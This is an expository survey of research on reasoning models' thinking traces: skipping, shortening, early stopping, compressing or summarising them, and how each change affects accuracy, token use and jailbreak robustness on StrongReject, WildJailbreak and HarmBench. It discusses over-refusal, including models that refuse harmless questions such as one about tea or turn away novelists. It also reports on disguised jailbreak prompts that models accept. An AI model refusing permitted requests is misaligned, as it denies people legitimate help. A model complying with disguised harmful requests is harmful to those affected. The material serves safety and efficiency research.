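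A model might refuse a disguised harmful prompt because it recognises the harmful request, which is the right reason to refuse, or because it reacts to the elaborate disguise. If it reacts to the disguise, it will also turn away novelists and people setting up a role-playing game. WildJailbreak also includes harmless prompts in the same style, and testing a model on them could show which of the two is causing its refusals.

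An empty thinking trace may itself cue a model to refuse. Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, studied which topics R1-Distill-Llama-70B avoids, many of them sensitive for the Chinese Communist Party. The model often closed its trace immediately and then declined to answer. In a balanced set of 300 responses, 96% of the refusals had an empty trace. Only 60% of the responses with an empty trace were refusals, because many ordinary short answers had one too.

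They then forced an empty trace on 100 varied, harmless queries that the model normally answered. It refused three of them, including a question about the types of tea and where they come from. The model's token probabilities also favoured refusal more than they did after a complete trace. An empty trace therefore seems to push the model towards refusing everyday questions, but only weakly. None of the queries sounded dangerous or was disguised, so the experiment provides little evidence about how the model would treat a harmless request that looks suspicious.

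*OpenThoughts* provides baseline over-refusal rates for the OpenThinker models with thinking on. OpenThinker-7B wrongly refused 4.4% of the safe prompts in XSTest, and its two successors refused 2.4% and 5.6%. Running the same prompts with an empty trace would take little compute and would show whether the rise in StrongReject refusals from 37.29% to 79.79% came with a rise in over-refusal.

### What the models lose

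Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that ZeroThink gives up the advantages of thinking but do not measure the loss. Zhao and colleagues found that it can be severe. On MMLU-Pro, QwQ-32B lost 24.70 points and R1-Distill-Llama-70B lost 30.40. All five models scored lower on LiveBench. Instruction-following scores fell by 11 to 17 points in three models and rose slightly in the other two. Conversation scores barely changed, except for R1-Distill-Llama-70B, which lost 0.70 points out of 10.

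s1.1-32B is the exception on MMLU-Pro, with a gain of 4.61 points. Its score with full deliberation was unusually poor, though, and even after the gain it remained almost 19 points below its chat parent. The same is true more generally. Without thinking, all four distilled models scored well below their parents on MMLU-Pro, LiveBench and IFEval. Someone who wants a chat model's helpfulness would do better to use the chat model than a distilled reasoning model with its trace removed.

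R1-Distill-Llama-70B refused only three of Rager and colleagues' 100 harmless queries, so over-refusal is unlikely to explain much of its drop in score on MMLU-Pro. More plausibly, these models learned to work through problems in the reasoning trace and do too little of that work in the answer when the trace is skipped.

### Mathematics and programming

Ma and colleagues make the best case for skipping. Their main model was R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, and they tested it on competition mathematics, programming and formal theorem proving, using the stock sentence. Their main measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k responses is correct. If a model writes n responses to a problem and c of them are correct, then

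pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

averaged over problems, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With four responses of which one is correct, pass@2 is 1 − 3/6, or 50%.

Skipping thinking matched full thinking at every k on the two theorem-proving benchmarks, MiniF2F and ProofNet, while using 3.3 to 3.7 times fewer tokens. Both benchmarks are hard, and Ma and colleagues leave open why skipping does so well on them. On the other five benchmarks, skipping mostly did worse on a single attempt but caught up as k grew, using 2.0 to 5.1 times fewer tokens.

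They also compared the two modes using similar numbers of tokens. When a response reached a token limit, the software ended any unfinished thinking and prompted the model for a final answer. With about 700 tokens on AMC 2023, a school mathematics competition, the model scored 51.3% without thinking and 28.9% with it. At around 3,500 tokens, thinking did better on a single attempt, but skipping it did better with two or more. The tight limits favour skipping almost by design, since they compare a complete short solution with a long one that has been cut off. They show that skipping thinking works better than interrupting it, which is useful to know when tokens are scarce.

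Pass@k only helps a user who can tell which response is correct. In theorem proving, the proof checker Lean can verify each response. Sampling several proofs in parallel without thinking and keeping one that passed solved 36.38% of MiniF2F, compared with 34.84% for a single attempt with full thinking. The wait, measured by the length of the longest response, fell from 7,767 tokens to 1,200, and total token use fell almost fourfold.

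When no checker was available, Ma and colleagues chose an answer by a vote among the samples, giving more weight to those the model had generated with more confidence. The table compares both modes under this method at equal token limits. The pass@k column shows what a perfect selector would have achieved.

| Benchmark | Token limit | Vote, thinking | Vote, skipping | Pass@k, thinking → skipping |
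|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 3,500 | 46.67 | 50.00 | 73.33 → 77.30 |
| AIME 2025 | 3,500 | 30.00 | 33.33 | 40.00 → 53.73 |
| AIME 2025 | 4,000 | 40.00 | 40.00 | 50.00 → 57.70 |
| AMC 2023 | 2,400 | 77.50 | 85.00 | 92.50 → 95.00 |
| OlympiadBench | 3,000 | 58.46 | 55.79 | 69.44 → 71.22 |

Voting captures only part of the potential, and the advantage of skipping is small. Each AIME contest year has 30 problems, so a difference of 3.33 points is one problem. Ma and colleagues write that skipping consistently outperforms thinking on OlympiadBench, but at the highest limit in their table, skipping scores 2.67 points lower. They also claim better accuracy on that benchmark (55.79% against 54.1%) with one-ninth of the wait, but this compares a vote among several responses without thinking to a single response with thinking.

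Skipping thinking was less effective for programming. On LiveCodeBench, models did better on single attempts when they thought first, even with small token budgets, probably because skipping thinking saved few tokens there. Choosing among several attempts was also difficult. Voting does not work for programs because two correct programs rarely match word for word, and picking the most confident response was unreliable.

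Tan and colleagues tested some of the same models and got a different picture. Each cell shows full deliberation first, then skipping.

| Benchmark | 7B accuracy (%) | 7B tokens | 32B accuracy (%) | 32B tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 92.3 → 87.6 | 1,687 → 268 | 95.8 → 95.9 | 1,453 → 1,280 |
| MATH-500 | 93.0 → 78.0 | 4,100 → 781 | 94.0 → 94.2 | 3,462 → 3,550 |
| AIME 2025 | 40.0 → 26.7 | 15,024 → 1,352 | 66.7 → 60.0 | 11,155 → 13,933 |
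| GPQA Diamond | 47.5 → 19.2 | 8,447 → 688 | 62.1 → 62.6 | 6,690 → 6,576 |

R1-Distill-Qwen-32B lost almost no accuracy but also saved almost no tokens. Tan and colleagues suggest that it had learned to reason so thoroughly that it started reasoning again in the answer. Ma and colleagues cut the same model's token use by a factor of two or more. The prompts may explain the difference, because Tan and colleagues asked for step-by-step reasoning in their evaluations, while Ma and colleagues asked for a direct answer. An instruction to reason may be enough to undo the effect of a closed trace in a large model.

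R1-Distill-Qwen-7B did stop reasoning at length, and its scores fell more on harder material. It lost 4.7 points on the elementary word problems in GSM8K, 15.0 on the competition problems in MATH-500 and 28.3 on the graduate-level science questions in GPQA Diamond. Its final GPQA Diamond score of 19.2% is below the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions, so some responses probably contained no usable answer. *AdaptThink* similarly found that, in mathematics, thinking brought the same model notable benefits only on challenging problems.

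## Shortening the thinking trace

Reasoning models lose much of their ability on hard problems when they skip the trace, so an obvious compromise is to keep some of it. Researchers use "less thinking" and similar names for three different procedures. Jiang and colleagues tested a LessThink mode, which supplies one stock sentence as the whole trace. Zhao and colleagues let the model finish its trace, cut it at a chosen percentage of its length and had the model answer from what remained. Other researchers train models to write shorter traces on their own.

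LessThink and training save computation. With LessThink, the model generates no thinking because the sentence arrives with the input. A trained model saves tokens on each query where its traces are actually shorter. Cutting a trace at a percentage of its length saves nothing, because the model has to finish the trace before the cutoff can be located. If the trace has T tokens and the answer has A, answering from half the trace still requires generating T + A tokens, the same as full deliberation. Percentage cuts are therefore useful for studying thinking, but not for saving computation. A fixed token limit can save tokens, as can a rule that stops the model while it is still thinking.

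### One stock sentence, or many extra thoughts

Jiang and colleagues also tested MoreThink, the opposite of LessThink. This mode replaces the end-of-thinking marker whenever the model generates it, and can add a word such as "Wait" to prolong the thinking. It ends after ten replacements or 10,000 thinking tokens. The table gives the percentage of responses that Llama-Guard rated safe.

| Model | StrongReject, LessThink | StrongReject, full | StrongReject, MoreThink | WildJailbreak, LessThink | WildJailbreak, full | WildJailbreak, MoreThink |
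|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 71.2 | 19.2 | 31.0 | 68.4 | 48.8 | 61.2 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 94.2 | 36.4 | 42.2 | 64.0 | 49.6 | 52.0 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 98.1 | 46.6 | 61.3 | 70.8 | 48.8 | 52.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 99.4 | 42.8 | 73.2 | 81.2 | 54.8 | 57.6 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 99.7 | 50.5 | 76.4 | 92.4 | 57.2 | 58.8 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 99.7 | 55.3 | 86.9 | 94.8 | 67.2 | 73.6 |

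On direct requests, LessThink works almost as well as an empty trace for every model except the smallest. The two modes differ more on jailbreak prompts, where the 7B model's score rises from 49.6% to 64.0% with LessThink's stock sentence and to 89.2% with an empty trace. The gap shrinks to 4 points in the 70B model.

The stock sentence contains nothing unsafe for Llama-Guard to flag, so the gap must come from the answers. The sentence's wording may be partly responsible, since stating that the model "can answer" the request could push a small model towards complying. Jiang and colleagues tested only one sentence, so this remains a guess.

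MoreThink raised safety too, from 55.3% to 86.9% for the 70B model on StrongReject. In a test with five responses to each of 60 StrongReject prompts, the share of prompts for which all five responses were safe rose from 33.3% to 68.3%. Full deliberation was the least safe of the three modes for all six models on both benchmarks, although most of the MoreThink gains on WildJailbreak were under 4 points, a small difference on 250 prompts.

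Forcing the model to write more made its responses safer, even though unsafe responses tended to be longer than safe ones in the same study. Safety therefore doesn't simply fall as traces get longer. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a longer trace gives the model a chance to reflect on where its reasoning is heading. It may then reconsider a decision to comply. Skipping the trace can also help, because the model then cannot reason its way into complying. The added word matters too, because "Wait" prompts doubt in a way that neutral filler would not, so MoreThink changes the trace's content as well as its length.

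Some of the gain may come from how the judge, Llama-Guard, scores long responses. For the scores in the table, the model always picked its most likely token, so a MoreThink trace should begin with the same text as the ordinary one, including any harmful passages. Llama-Guard may have missed or discounted those passages in a much longer response. Scoring the answers separately would show how much safer they became. MoreThink also takes a lot of compute, and the same kind of intervention made the small model that Fu and colleagues tested worse at following instructions.

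### Limits between zero and a thousand tokens

LessThink does not cover the many lengths between one sentence and a full trace. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested some of these lengths by limiting the traces of three distilled R1 models (7B, 8B and 14B) to 1,024 tokens and then to progressively fewer. On StrongReject, the harmful-compliance rate fell fairly steadily as the limit tightened. The paper describes this as a positive correlation between length and robustness, but its results show a negative one.

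On WildJailbreak, harmful compliance stayed high as thinking was shortened from 1,024 tokens to 32, and dropped sharply only near zero. A few dozen tokens, or about one or two sentences, were apparently enough for these models to accept a disguised request. This fits the weak LessThink results for the smaller models.

Moderately shortening the trace does little to improve safety on jailbreak prompts. Removing it entirely does improve safety, but Chen and colleagues found that it also lowered the 7B model's score on AIME 2024 from 50.0% to 19.3% and the 14B model's from 56.7% to 21.1%.

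### Cutting a finished trace

Zhao and colleagues inserted the end marker after 10, 20, 50, 60, 80 or 90% of the original trace. They call this fraction the thinking ratio, where 0 is zero-thinking and 1 is the full trace, and plotted each benchmark score against it. For both s1.1-32B and QwQ-32B, the best ratio differed across most of the benchmarks and was generally below 1.

Removing QwQ-32B's thinking trace greatly increased its refusals on WildJailbreak but lowered its MMLU-Pro score, so no single ratio can suit every task. The same ratio also leaves different amounts of thinking in different models, because some write much longer traces. On StrongReject, a 10% cut left s1.1-32B with around 275 tokens on average but QwQ-32B with only about 50 to 120.

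Zhao and colleagues conclude that models should adapt their thinking to the task. The variation between benchmarks supports this. However, the best score on each curve is a poor guide to what a user would gain, because readers pick it out after seeing all the scores.

Suppose all seven settings, the six cuts and the full trace, are equally good, with a true accuracy of 50%. A test on 500 prompts has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 500), or about 2.2 points. The highest of seven independent measurements will on average be 1.35 standard errors too high, so the top setting will appear to score about 53%. A user who adopts that setting will get about 50% on new prompts. The full trace would also come first only one time in seven.

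The real bias is probably smaller, because all the settings share the same prompts and parts of the same traces. It also shrinks as the test gets larger, to about 0.6 points on the 12,000 questions of MMLU-Pro. Researchers can avoid it by choosing the ratio on one set of prompts and reporting the score on another.

The problem grows when the choice is made separately for each question. *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) calculates a ceiling on the accuracy that such choices could reach. Its "oracle" uses the correct answer to each question to select the smallest of 12 token budgets, from 512 to 32,768, at which the model gets it right. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b averaged 82.4% on mathematics and science with full thinking and 89.4% with the oracle. On two tests of factual accuracy, a distilled 8B model rose from 54.0% to 73.0%.

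Lucky guesses contribute to these gains. A model guessing at random on a four-option question would be right at least once in 12 independent tries 97% of the time, which would count as a success under the oracle. The effect is weaker in practice because the 12 budgets are not independent. Still, a real stopping rule has no access to the correct answer, so it is unlikely to match the oracle's accuracy.

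### Stopping when the model seems sure

A stopping rule has to judge from the unfinished trace whether more thinking is worthwhile. Many rules ask the model for a trial answer and measure how confident it is. The CoDE-Stop method, from Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2026), in *Early Stopping for Large Reasoning Models via Confidence Dynamics*, works as follows:

1. The model thinks until it reaches a natural break, such as a new paragraph or the word "Wait". Call this check k, at token position T_k.
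2. The software adds a short prompt for the final answer. The model writes a trial answer, and its confidence c_k is the average probability it gave to the tokens of that answer.
3. If c_k reaches a threshold, thinking stops. The threshold starts near 0.9 and rises over the first two checks to a fixed maximum.
4. Otherwise the software tests whether the trace is going badly. It marks check i as unstable if 2c_i − c_{i−1} < 0.55, and adds up the unstable checks so far, giving each the weight log(T_k/T_i) + 1. If the total reaches a second threshold, thinking stops as well.
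5. If neither condition holds, the software discards the trial answer and the model continues its trace. Once thinking stops, the model writes its final answer.

The expression in step 4 projects the latest change in confidence one check ahead. A fall from 0.70 to 0.60 projects to 0.50 and counts as unstable, while a rise from 0.50 to 0.60 projects to 0.70 and does not. The weights count early instability more heavily because confidence best distinguished correct traces from incorrect ones near the start. DEER, an older method described by Tan and colleagues, uses a fixed confidence threshold and has no equivalent of step 4.

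Stopping unpromising traces early can save many tokens. On AIME problems, Qwen3-4B's correct traces averaged 12,000 tokens and its incorrect ones more than 25,000. Hosseini and colleagues report that CoDE-Stop used 25 to 50% fewer tokens than full thinking, even counting those spent on trial answers. They set the main thresholds on 40 separate competition problems rather than choosing the best ones after seeing the test results. However, they also rescaled the instability threshold by each benchmark's average trace length.

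Confidence is a flawed signal for when to stop thinking because it tends to rise over time even on traces that end in a wrong answer. *When Is Thinking Enough?* (2026) cites similar evidence of overconfidence and proposes asking the model whether its thinking so far is sufficient. Another common signal is agreement between successive trial answers. *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (2026) notes that several of these rules have no statistical bound on the risk of stopping wrongly. Thought Calibration, which reads the model's internal activations, does have such a bound.

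Nguyen and colleagues compared ten methods on five models and eight benchmarks. They recorded each full trace once and replayed it for every method, so all ten were tested on the same thinking. These are accuracies for gpt-oss-20b, in percent.

| Policy | Mathematics and science | Programming | Factual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No thinking | 38.1 | 38.5 | 53.6 |
| CoDE-Stop | 60.1 | 42.4 | 59.3 |
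| DEER | 77.3 | 52.8 | 59.4 |
| Statistical Early Exit | 82.4 | 51.4 | 60.9 |
| Full thinking | 82.4 | 51.0 | 61.1 |
| Oracle | 89.4 | 62.4 | 70.3 |

Statistical Early Exit kept its accuracy largely by stopping late, so it saved few tokens. CoDE-Stop lost 22 points on mathematics and science despite good results on the models it was developed with, so thresholds that suit one model may not suit another. Thought Calibration did worse without its original model and data. After Nguyen and colleagues retrained it for Qwen3.5-4B, the model scored 30.8% on mathematics and science, below the 46.9% it scored without thinking.

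Most stopping rules failed most often by ending the thinking too early. *TERMINATOR* (2026), which trains a predictor to find where the final answer first appears, acknowledges that on harder problems the thinking after that point may be needed for self-correction. A model that keeps thinking can also abandon a correct answer. In one example, gpt-oss-20b correctly identified two options in a TruthfulQA question as true, then thought of an exception involving trade secrets and settled on only one.

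A model may continue reasoning in its final answer after its trace is closed early, which reduces the number of tokens saved. With the earliest stops, nearly half of Qwen3.5-4B's final answers contained signs of continued thinking, such as "wait" or "hmm", while gpt-oss-20b's contained almost none.

None of the eight benchmarks contains harmful requests. There is no reason to expect confidence to indicate safety, since a model can be just as sure of a harmful answer. Trial answers are also hard to use when the answer is long. In programming tasks, for example, the first 20 tokens are often routine import statements, and the model's confidence in them is little evidence of whether the program will work.

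### Training models to write less

Training a model to think more briefly avoids the need to interrupt it. *SABER* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning on 2,000 mathematics and coding examples. Each example usually had a token budget well below the number of tokens the base model had used to think about it. The model earned 1 point for a correct answer and lost 0.4 for going over the budget, so an overlong correct answer still scored higher than a short wrong one. It lost another 0.4 if its trace had less than 20% or more than 120% of the base model's tokens, which discouraged it from skipping the reasoning.

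In its fast mode, the trained 1.5B model scored 83.5% on the MATH benchmark, against 80.6% for the base model, with 65.4% fewer tokens. The training raised accuracy and the shorter thinking then lowered it somewhat, since the same trained model scored 85.2% in its slowest mode. The 7B model had less to gain from training. Its fast mode lowered accuracy on MATH from 92.4% to 87.2% and on a set of logic puzzles from 36.4% to 30.6%.

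### Whether shorter traces remain trustworthy

Developers usually judge compressed thinking by accuracy and token counts, but training that shortens traces could also change behaviour that these measures don't capture. In *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared compressed models with their uncompressed versions across six base models of 1.5B to 32B parameters. They measured safety on the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench, with Llama Guard 3 as the judge, and on AgentHarm, where a model can use tools to carry out harmful tasks. They measured resistance to hallucination with FaithEval, by testing whether models admit that a text does not contain the answer to a question. They used MMLU-ProX to test knowledge and reasoning in 29 languages.

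The team tested the widest range of methods on Qwen3-8B. L1 uses reinforcement learning to train a model to keep within a length limit. BeConcise only adds the instruction "Be concise." to the system prompt, and TokenSkip removes less important tokens from the trace. The last row shows the team's own variant, trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which teaches a model to favour one response over another. Lower scores in the AgentHarm column are safer.

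| Qwen3-8B version | HarmBench, safe (%) | HarmBench trace (tokens) | AgentHarm, tasks completed (%) | MMLU-ProX (%) | FaithEval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 68.8 | 682 | 55.5 | 65.9 | 75.8 |
| L1-Exact | 58.8 | 553 | 61.7 | 68.2 | 79.0 |
| L1-Max | 58.0 | 505 | 61.3 | 67.2 | 76.2 |
| BeConcise | 63.0 | 880 | 52.0 | 69.0 | 73.4 |
| TokenSkip | 65.3 | 500 | 54.3 | 60.3 | 75.0 |
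| DPO | 65.0 | 648 | 55.4 | 65.6 | 75.0 |

All five compressed versions gave fewer safe responses on HarmBench. A difference of 3 or 4 points on 400 prompts could be chance, but L1's loss of about 10 points is too large for that. L1 also completed more harmful tasks on AgentHarm. Its multilingual and hallucination scores improved, so checking only those would have missed the losses.

The size of the loss does not correspond to the length of the traces. TokenSkip produced the shortest traces on HarmBench and had the smallest loss, while BeConcise made the traces 29% longer and still lost 5.8 points. Zeng and colleagues suggest two explanations: that training overwrites earlier safety training, and that a shorter trace leaves less room to consider harm. Neither explains the loss with BeConcise, which does not change the weights and made the traces longer.

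Results on the other base models are just as uneven:

- On the small DeepScaleR-1.5B, L1 barely changed safety but lowered the FaithEval score from 51.0% to 34.6% or 36.6%, depending on the version. Thinkless, which trains a model to choose when to think, caused a similar drop on R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, from 53.2% to 36.4%.
- VeriThinker, which trains a model on checking solutions, cost R1-Distill-Qwen-7B 10.2 points on MMLU-ProX and only 1 point on HarmBench.
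- For R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, Zeng and colleagues tested five versions made by merging its weights with another model's. Two became slightly safer, rising from 71.5% to 75.2% on HarmBench, and three fell to between 62.0% and 64.5%. One of the safer two had cut its average trace there from 1,378 tokens to 224.
- A pruned version of QwQ-32B-Preview fell from 64.2% to 54.2% on HarmBench but improved on the multilingual and hallucination tests.

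To compare such different models, Zeng and colleagues combine each score S and trace length L with the uncompressed values S₀ and L₀:

E = (S/S₀)² · √(L₀/L)

A value above 1 counts as a net benefit. The pruned QwQ model scores 1.02 for safety because halving its traces outweighs a 10-percentage-point drop in safety. Under this formula, any model that halves its traces can lose 16% of its original safety score and still break even. The authors warn that combined scores can hide safety losses, and this score hides them even when it is applied to safety alone.

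Their DPO variant is meant to show that compression need not do much damage. They trained it on pairs of responses in which the preferred one was both shorter and better. On Qwen3-8B, it cut traces by 19.3% with almost no change in accuracy on GSM8K (94.5% to 94.8%) and MATH-500 (63.0% to 63.4%). Its safety score fell by 3.8 points, compared with about 10 for L1, and its multilingual and hallucination scores stayed within 1 point of the original model's.

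The 19.3% applies only to those two mathematics sets. On HarmBench the traces were 5% shorter, compared with 19 to 26% for L1, so the smaller safety loss came with much less compression. On AIME 2024 and 2025 the traces grew by 4.5% and 6.7%, and the model solved one fewer problem on each. On GPQA Diamond the traces were 2.5% shorter and accuracy rose by 6.0 points.

The same recipe gave a stronger result on R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. The model's HarmBench traces shrank by 73%, from 1,378 tokens to 376, while its share of safe responses rose from 71.5% to 82.2%. Its multilingual and hallucination scores also improved. But none of the four benchmarks measures over-refusal, which could account for part of the safety gain.

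## Answering from a summary of the thinking

Summary-thinking lets the model finish its thinking before it is shortened, whereas a stopping rule can end the thinking before the model has worked out its answer. In the version that Zhao and colleagues tested, the reasoning model writes its full trace. The researchers then send GPT-4o the user's question and the trace, and instruct it to remove redundant detail but keep a coherent line of reasoning. GPT-4o's summary replaces the original trace between the thinking markers, and the reasoning model writes its answer from there.

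If G(x, r) is GPT-4o's summary of trace r for prompt x, the probability of answer a becomes

P(a | x) = Σ_r P(r | x) · P(a | x, G(x, r))

The summary depends on x as well as r because GPT-4o is given the question. GPT-4o is not instructed to leave mistakes uncorrected or to withhold a final answer.

In the paper's worked example, a user asks how to turn an aerosol can into a weapon. In its trace, the model goes over the dangers, briefly considers whether someone could modify the can, and decides to refuse. GPT-4o's five-sentence summary keeps the dangers and the refusal but leaves out the thought about modifying the can. A variant, Summary-Thinking-Plus, puts the first sentence of the original trace at the start of the summary. In this example, that sentence restates what the user wants. Zhao and colleagues added it because earlier work had suggested that the opening of a trace strongly affects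 accuracy.

### Results by model

Each cell shows full deliberation, then the summary, then the variant. The safety columns are refusal rates.

| Model | MMLU-Pro | LiveBench | IFEval | MT-Bench | StrongReject | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenThinker-7B | 39.04 → 42.66 → 42.61 | 20.81 → 12.48 → 14.57 | 32.72 → 28.10 → 28.83 | 7.58 → 7.47 → 7.66 | 37.29 → 50.83 → 37.50 | 12.45 → 8.70 → 8.05 |
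| OpenThinker-32B | 58.13 → 60.44 → 60.52 | 45.47 → 28.19 → 28.77 | 54.16 → 47.87 → 45.66 | 8.16 → 8.03 → 7.94 | 46.04 → 65.00 → 52.29 | 5.80 → 6.00 → 6.40 |
| s1.1-32B | 43.77 → 69.61 → 69.92 | 33.72 → 44.16 → 44.23 | 37.34 → 54.16 → 54.34 | 7.98 → 8.14 → 8.04 | 49.38 → 53.96 → 52.29 | 4.90 → 4.70 → 4.75 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 71.57 → 63.06 → 66.92 | 54.00 → 48.58 → 51.54 | 75.60 → 70.79 → 73.75 | 8.03 → 8.14 → 8.21 | 89.17 → 93.54 → 92.29 | 28.25 → 31.00 → 25.60 |
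| QwQ-32B | 72.94 → 76.07 → 76.18 | 68.64 → 66.64 → 68.44 | 75.60 → 77.26 → 78.92 | 8.51 → 8.57 → 8.67 | 95.00 → 93.33 → 95.00 | 10.65 → 11.60 → 12.35 |

The plain summary raised 10 of the 20 helpfulness scores in Zhao and colleagues' results, although they write that summaries consistently improve helpfulness. Four of those 10 gains were for s1.1-32B. QwQ-32B gained a little on three benchmarks and lost 2 points on LiveBench. Both OpenThinker models scored lower on LiveBench and IFEval, and OpenThinker-32B fell 17.28 points on LiveBench. R1-Distill-Llama-70B lost 8.51 points on MMLU-Pro and about 5 on each of LiveBench and IFEval.

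The large gains of s1.1-32B partly reflect its unusually low starting point. On MMLU-Pro, answering from the summary raised its score to 69.61%, slightly above the 67.07% of the chat model it was trained from. Many of its long traces may have contained the right answer without the model stating it properly, in which case almost any clear final answer would help.

A summary preserves much more ability than an empty trace. All five models scored 16 to 28 points higher on MMLU-Pro with a summary than with no thinking. Adding the first sentence of the trace to the summary slightly raised 16 of the 20 helpfulness scores. R1-Distill-Llama-70B benefited most, recovering 3 to 4 points on each of MMLU-Pro, LiveBench and IFEval.

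### The headline figure

The introduction to the paper reports that summary-thinking improved s1.1-32B and QwQ-32B by 59.74% and 4.44% on IFEval. Those percentages match the MMLU-Pro scores for the variant. The relative gain is the new score minus the old one, divided by the old one:

| Comparison with full deliberation | s1.1-32B | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro, variant | (69.92 − 43.77) / 43.77 = 59.74% | (76.18 − 72.94) / 72.94 = 4.44% |
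| IFEval, plain summary | (54.16 − 37.34) / 37.34 = 45.05% | (77.26 − 75.60) / 75.60 = 2.20% |
| IFEval, variant | (54.34 − 37.34) / 37.34 = 45.53% | (78.92 − 75.60) / 75.60 = 4.39% |

The AAAI version of Zhao and colleagues' paper still contains the error. The corrected gain for s1.1-32B remains large. For QwQ-32B, the plain summary's gain of 1.66 points equals nine more prompts out of 541, which could easily be chance.

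### Little change on jailbreak prompts

With the plain summary, refusal rates on WildJailbreak rose or fell by less than 4 points. An empty trace had made R1-Distill-Llama-70B and QwQ-32B refuse much more often, but the summary produced almost none of that increase. If a model has already accepted a disguised request in its thinking, the summary probably carries that decision into the answer.

On the direct requests in StrongReject, refusals rose for four of the five models, most for the two OpenThinker models. Restoring one sentence of the original trace reversed much of this increase. OpenThinker-7B fell from 50.83% to 37.50%, almost exactly its score with full deliberation, and OpenThinker-32B lost two thirds of its gain. An opening that restates the request in the model's own words may be enough to make the model respond as it did with the full trace. GPT-4o may also account for some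 of the original increase, since it has its own safety training and may omit harmful details from a summary or decline to write one. Zhao and colleagues again report no over-refusal rates.

### What GPT-4o may have added

GPT-4o may also have affected the helpfulness scores, by correcting a mistake in the trace or by solving the problem itself and putting its own answer in the summary. The reasoning model's score would then partly reflect GPT-4o's work.

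GPT-4o cannot have repaired most of the traces it summarised. If it had, the five models would have been answering from roughly the same solutions, and their MMLU-Pro scores would have been close together. Instead the scores ranged from 42.66% to 76.07%, and R1-Distill-Llama-70B got worse. GPT-4o may still have repaired some traces, which would help most where a trace was long and confused. Researchers could check by having each model summarise its own trace, or by counting how often the answer in the summary differs from the one in the trace.

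A related experiment suggests that help from another model is not enough by itself. In *Thought Manipulation*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025) had ordinary Qwen chat models write short outlines of how to solve a problem, then placed these between a reasoning model's thinking markers before it had done any thinking. The instructions prohibited calculations and final answers, and let the helper decline a hard problem, in which case the reasoning model thought as usual. With outlines from the strongest helper, Qwen-Max, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B fell from 68.9% to 21.1% on AIME 2024 and from 84.0% to 67.8% on MATH-500. It scored higher on both with an empty trace, at 43.3% and 69.4%. Outlines without results were therefore of little use to this model, and a summary is probably valuable for its worked-out content, whether that comes from the trace or from GPT-4o.

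QwQ-32B often does not answer directly from the thinking it is given. On 100 GSM8K problems, Liu and colleagues counted between 38 and 89 extra end markers in its responses, depending on the helper, which indicates that it had started thinking again. The distilled models produced none. QwQ-32B may also have started thinking again after reading GPT-4o's summaries, so its scores could reflect both the summary and further thinking.

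Liu and colleagues also measured safety on WildJailbreak with Llama Guard 3. They report an average gain of about 10%, but the gains across their 12 combinations of model and helper average 4.4 points, or about 7% of the starting scores. Outlines from the two larger helpers raised safety by 6 to 12 points, while those from the two smaller ones had little effect or, in one case, lowered it by almost 5 points. All three reasoning models scored above 95% with an empty trace.

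Unlike these outlines, summary-thinking saves no computation. Suppose a trace has 2,500 tokens, the summary 150 and the answer 400. Full deliberation generates 2,900 tokens, while summary-thinking generates 3,050 and also needs a second model to read the whole trace. A developer would therefore use summary-thinking only for its better answers.

### Is self-reflection the problem?

In the AAAI version, Zhao and colleagues compared s1.1-32B's original traces with the summaries. The most obvious difference was that the summaries contained much less self-reflection, in which a model questions or rechecks its work. The researchers suggest that this reduction may be a key factor in the gains.

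Summaries may help because they leave out reflection, which would fit Fu and colleagues' finding that forcing a small model to reconsider made it worse at following instructions. But the summaries also differ from the traces in length, style and author, and perhaps in correctness, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of removing reflection. OpenThinker-32B's results also count against this explanation. Its LiveBench and IFEval scores fell, even though it was trained from the same chat model as s1.1-32B, also learned from R1's traces, and had its thinking summarised by GPT-4o under the same instructions. Deleting only the reflective passages from the original traces would be a better test, because everything else would stay the same.

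### Models that summarise as they work

A model can also write its own summaries during the thinking and continue from them. *InftyThink* (2025) introduced this format, and *InftyThink+* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) added reinforcement learning. In each round, the model sees only the question and its latest summary. It thinks, then writes either an updated summary, which starts another round, or a conclusion, which ends the process. An easy problem needs only one round and no summary.

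Splitting long thinking into rounds, with a summary between them, makes it faster. Each new token attends to all the earlier ones, so the work of attention grows with the square of the length. Counting tokens in thousands, one trace of 24,000 tokens takes 24² = 576 units of work, while four rounds of 6,000 tokens take 4 × 6² = 144, a quarter as much, ignoring the summaries.

Yan and colleagues first taught the format by fine-tuning. They cut existing traces into segments of up to 6,000 tokens and had a small Qwen chat model summarise each one in at most 1,000. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the whole sequence of rounds. In one version, a correct answer reached in n rounds, with a maximum of φ = 5, earned

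R = 1 − ((n − 1)/φ)²

and a wrong answer earned nothing. One round is worth 1, three rounds 0.84 and five rounds 0.36. Every round receives the same reward, so an early summary gets credit if it leads to a correct answer later.

The table shows R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B after reinforcement learning. Tokens and seconds are averages over four mathematics and science benchmarks.

| Training | AIME 2024 (%) | GPQA Diamond (%) | Tokens | Seconds |
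|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary traces | 38.75 | 29.81 | 14,450 | 149 |
| Self-summarising, reward for correctness only | 50.94 | 37.50 | 20,020 | 100 |
| Self-summarising, reward for fewer rounds as well | 43.96 | 35.46 | 10,660 | 48 |

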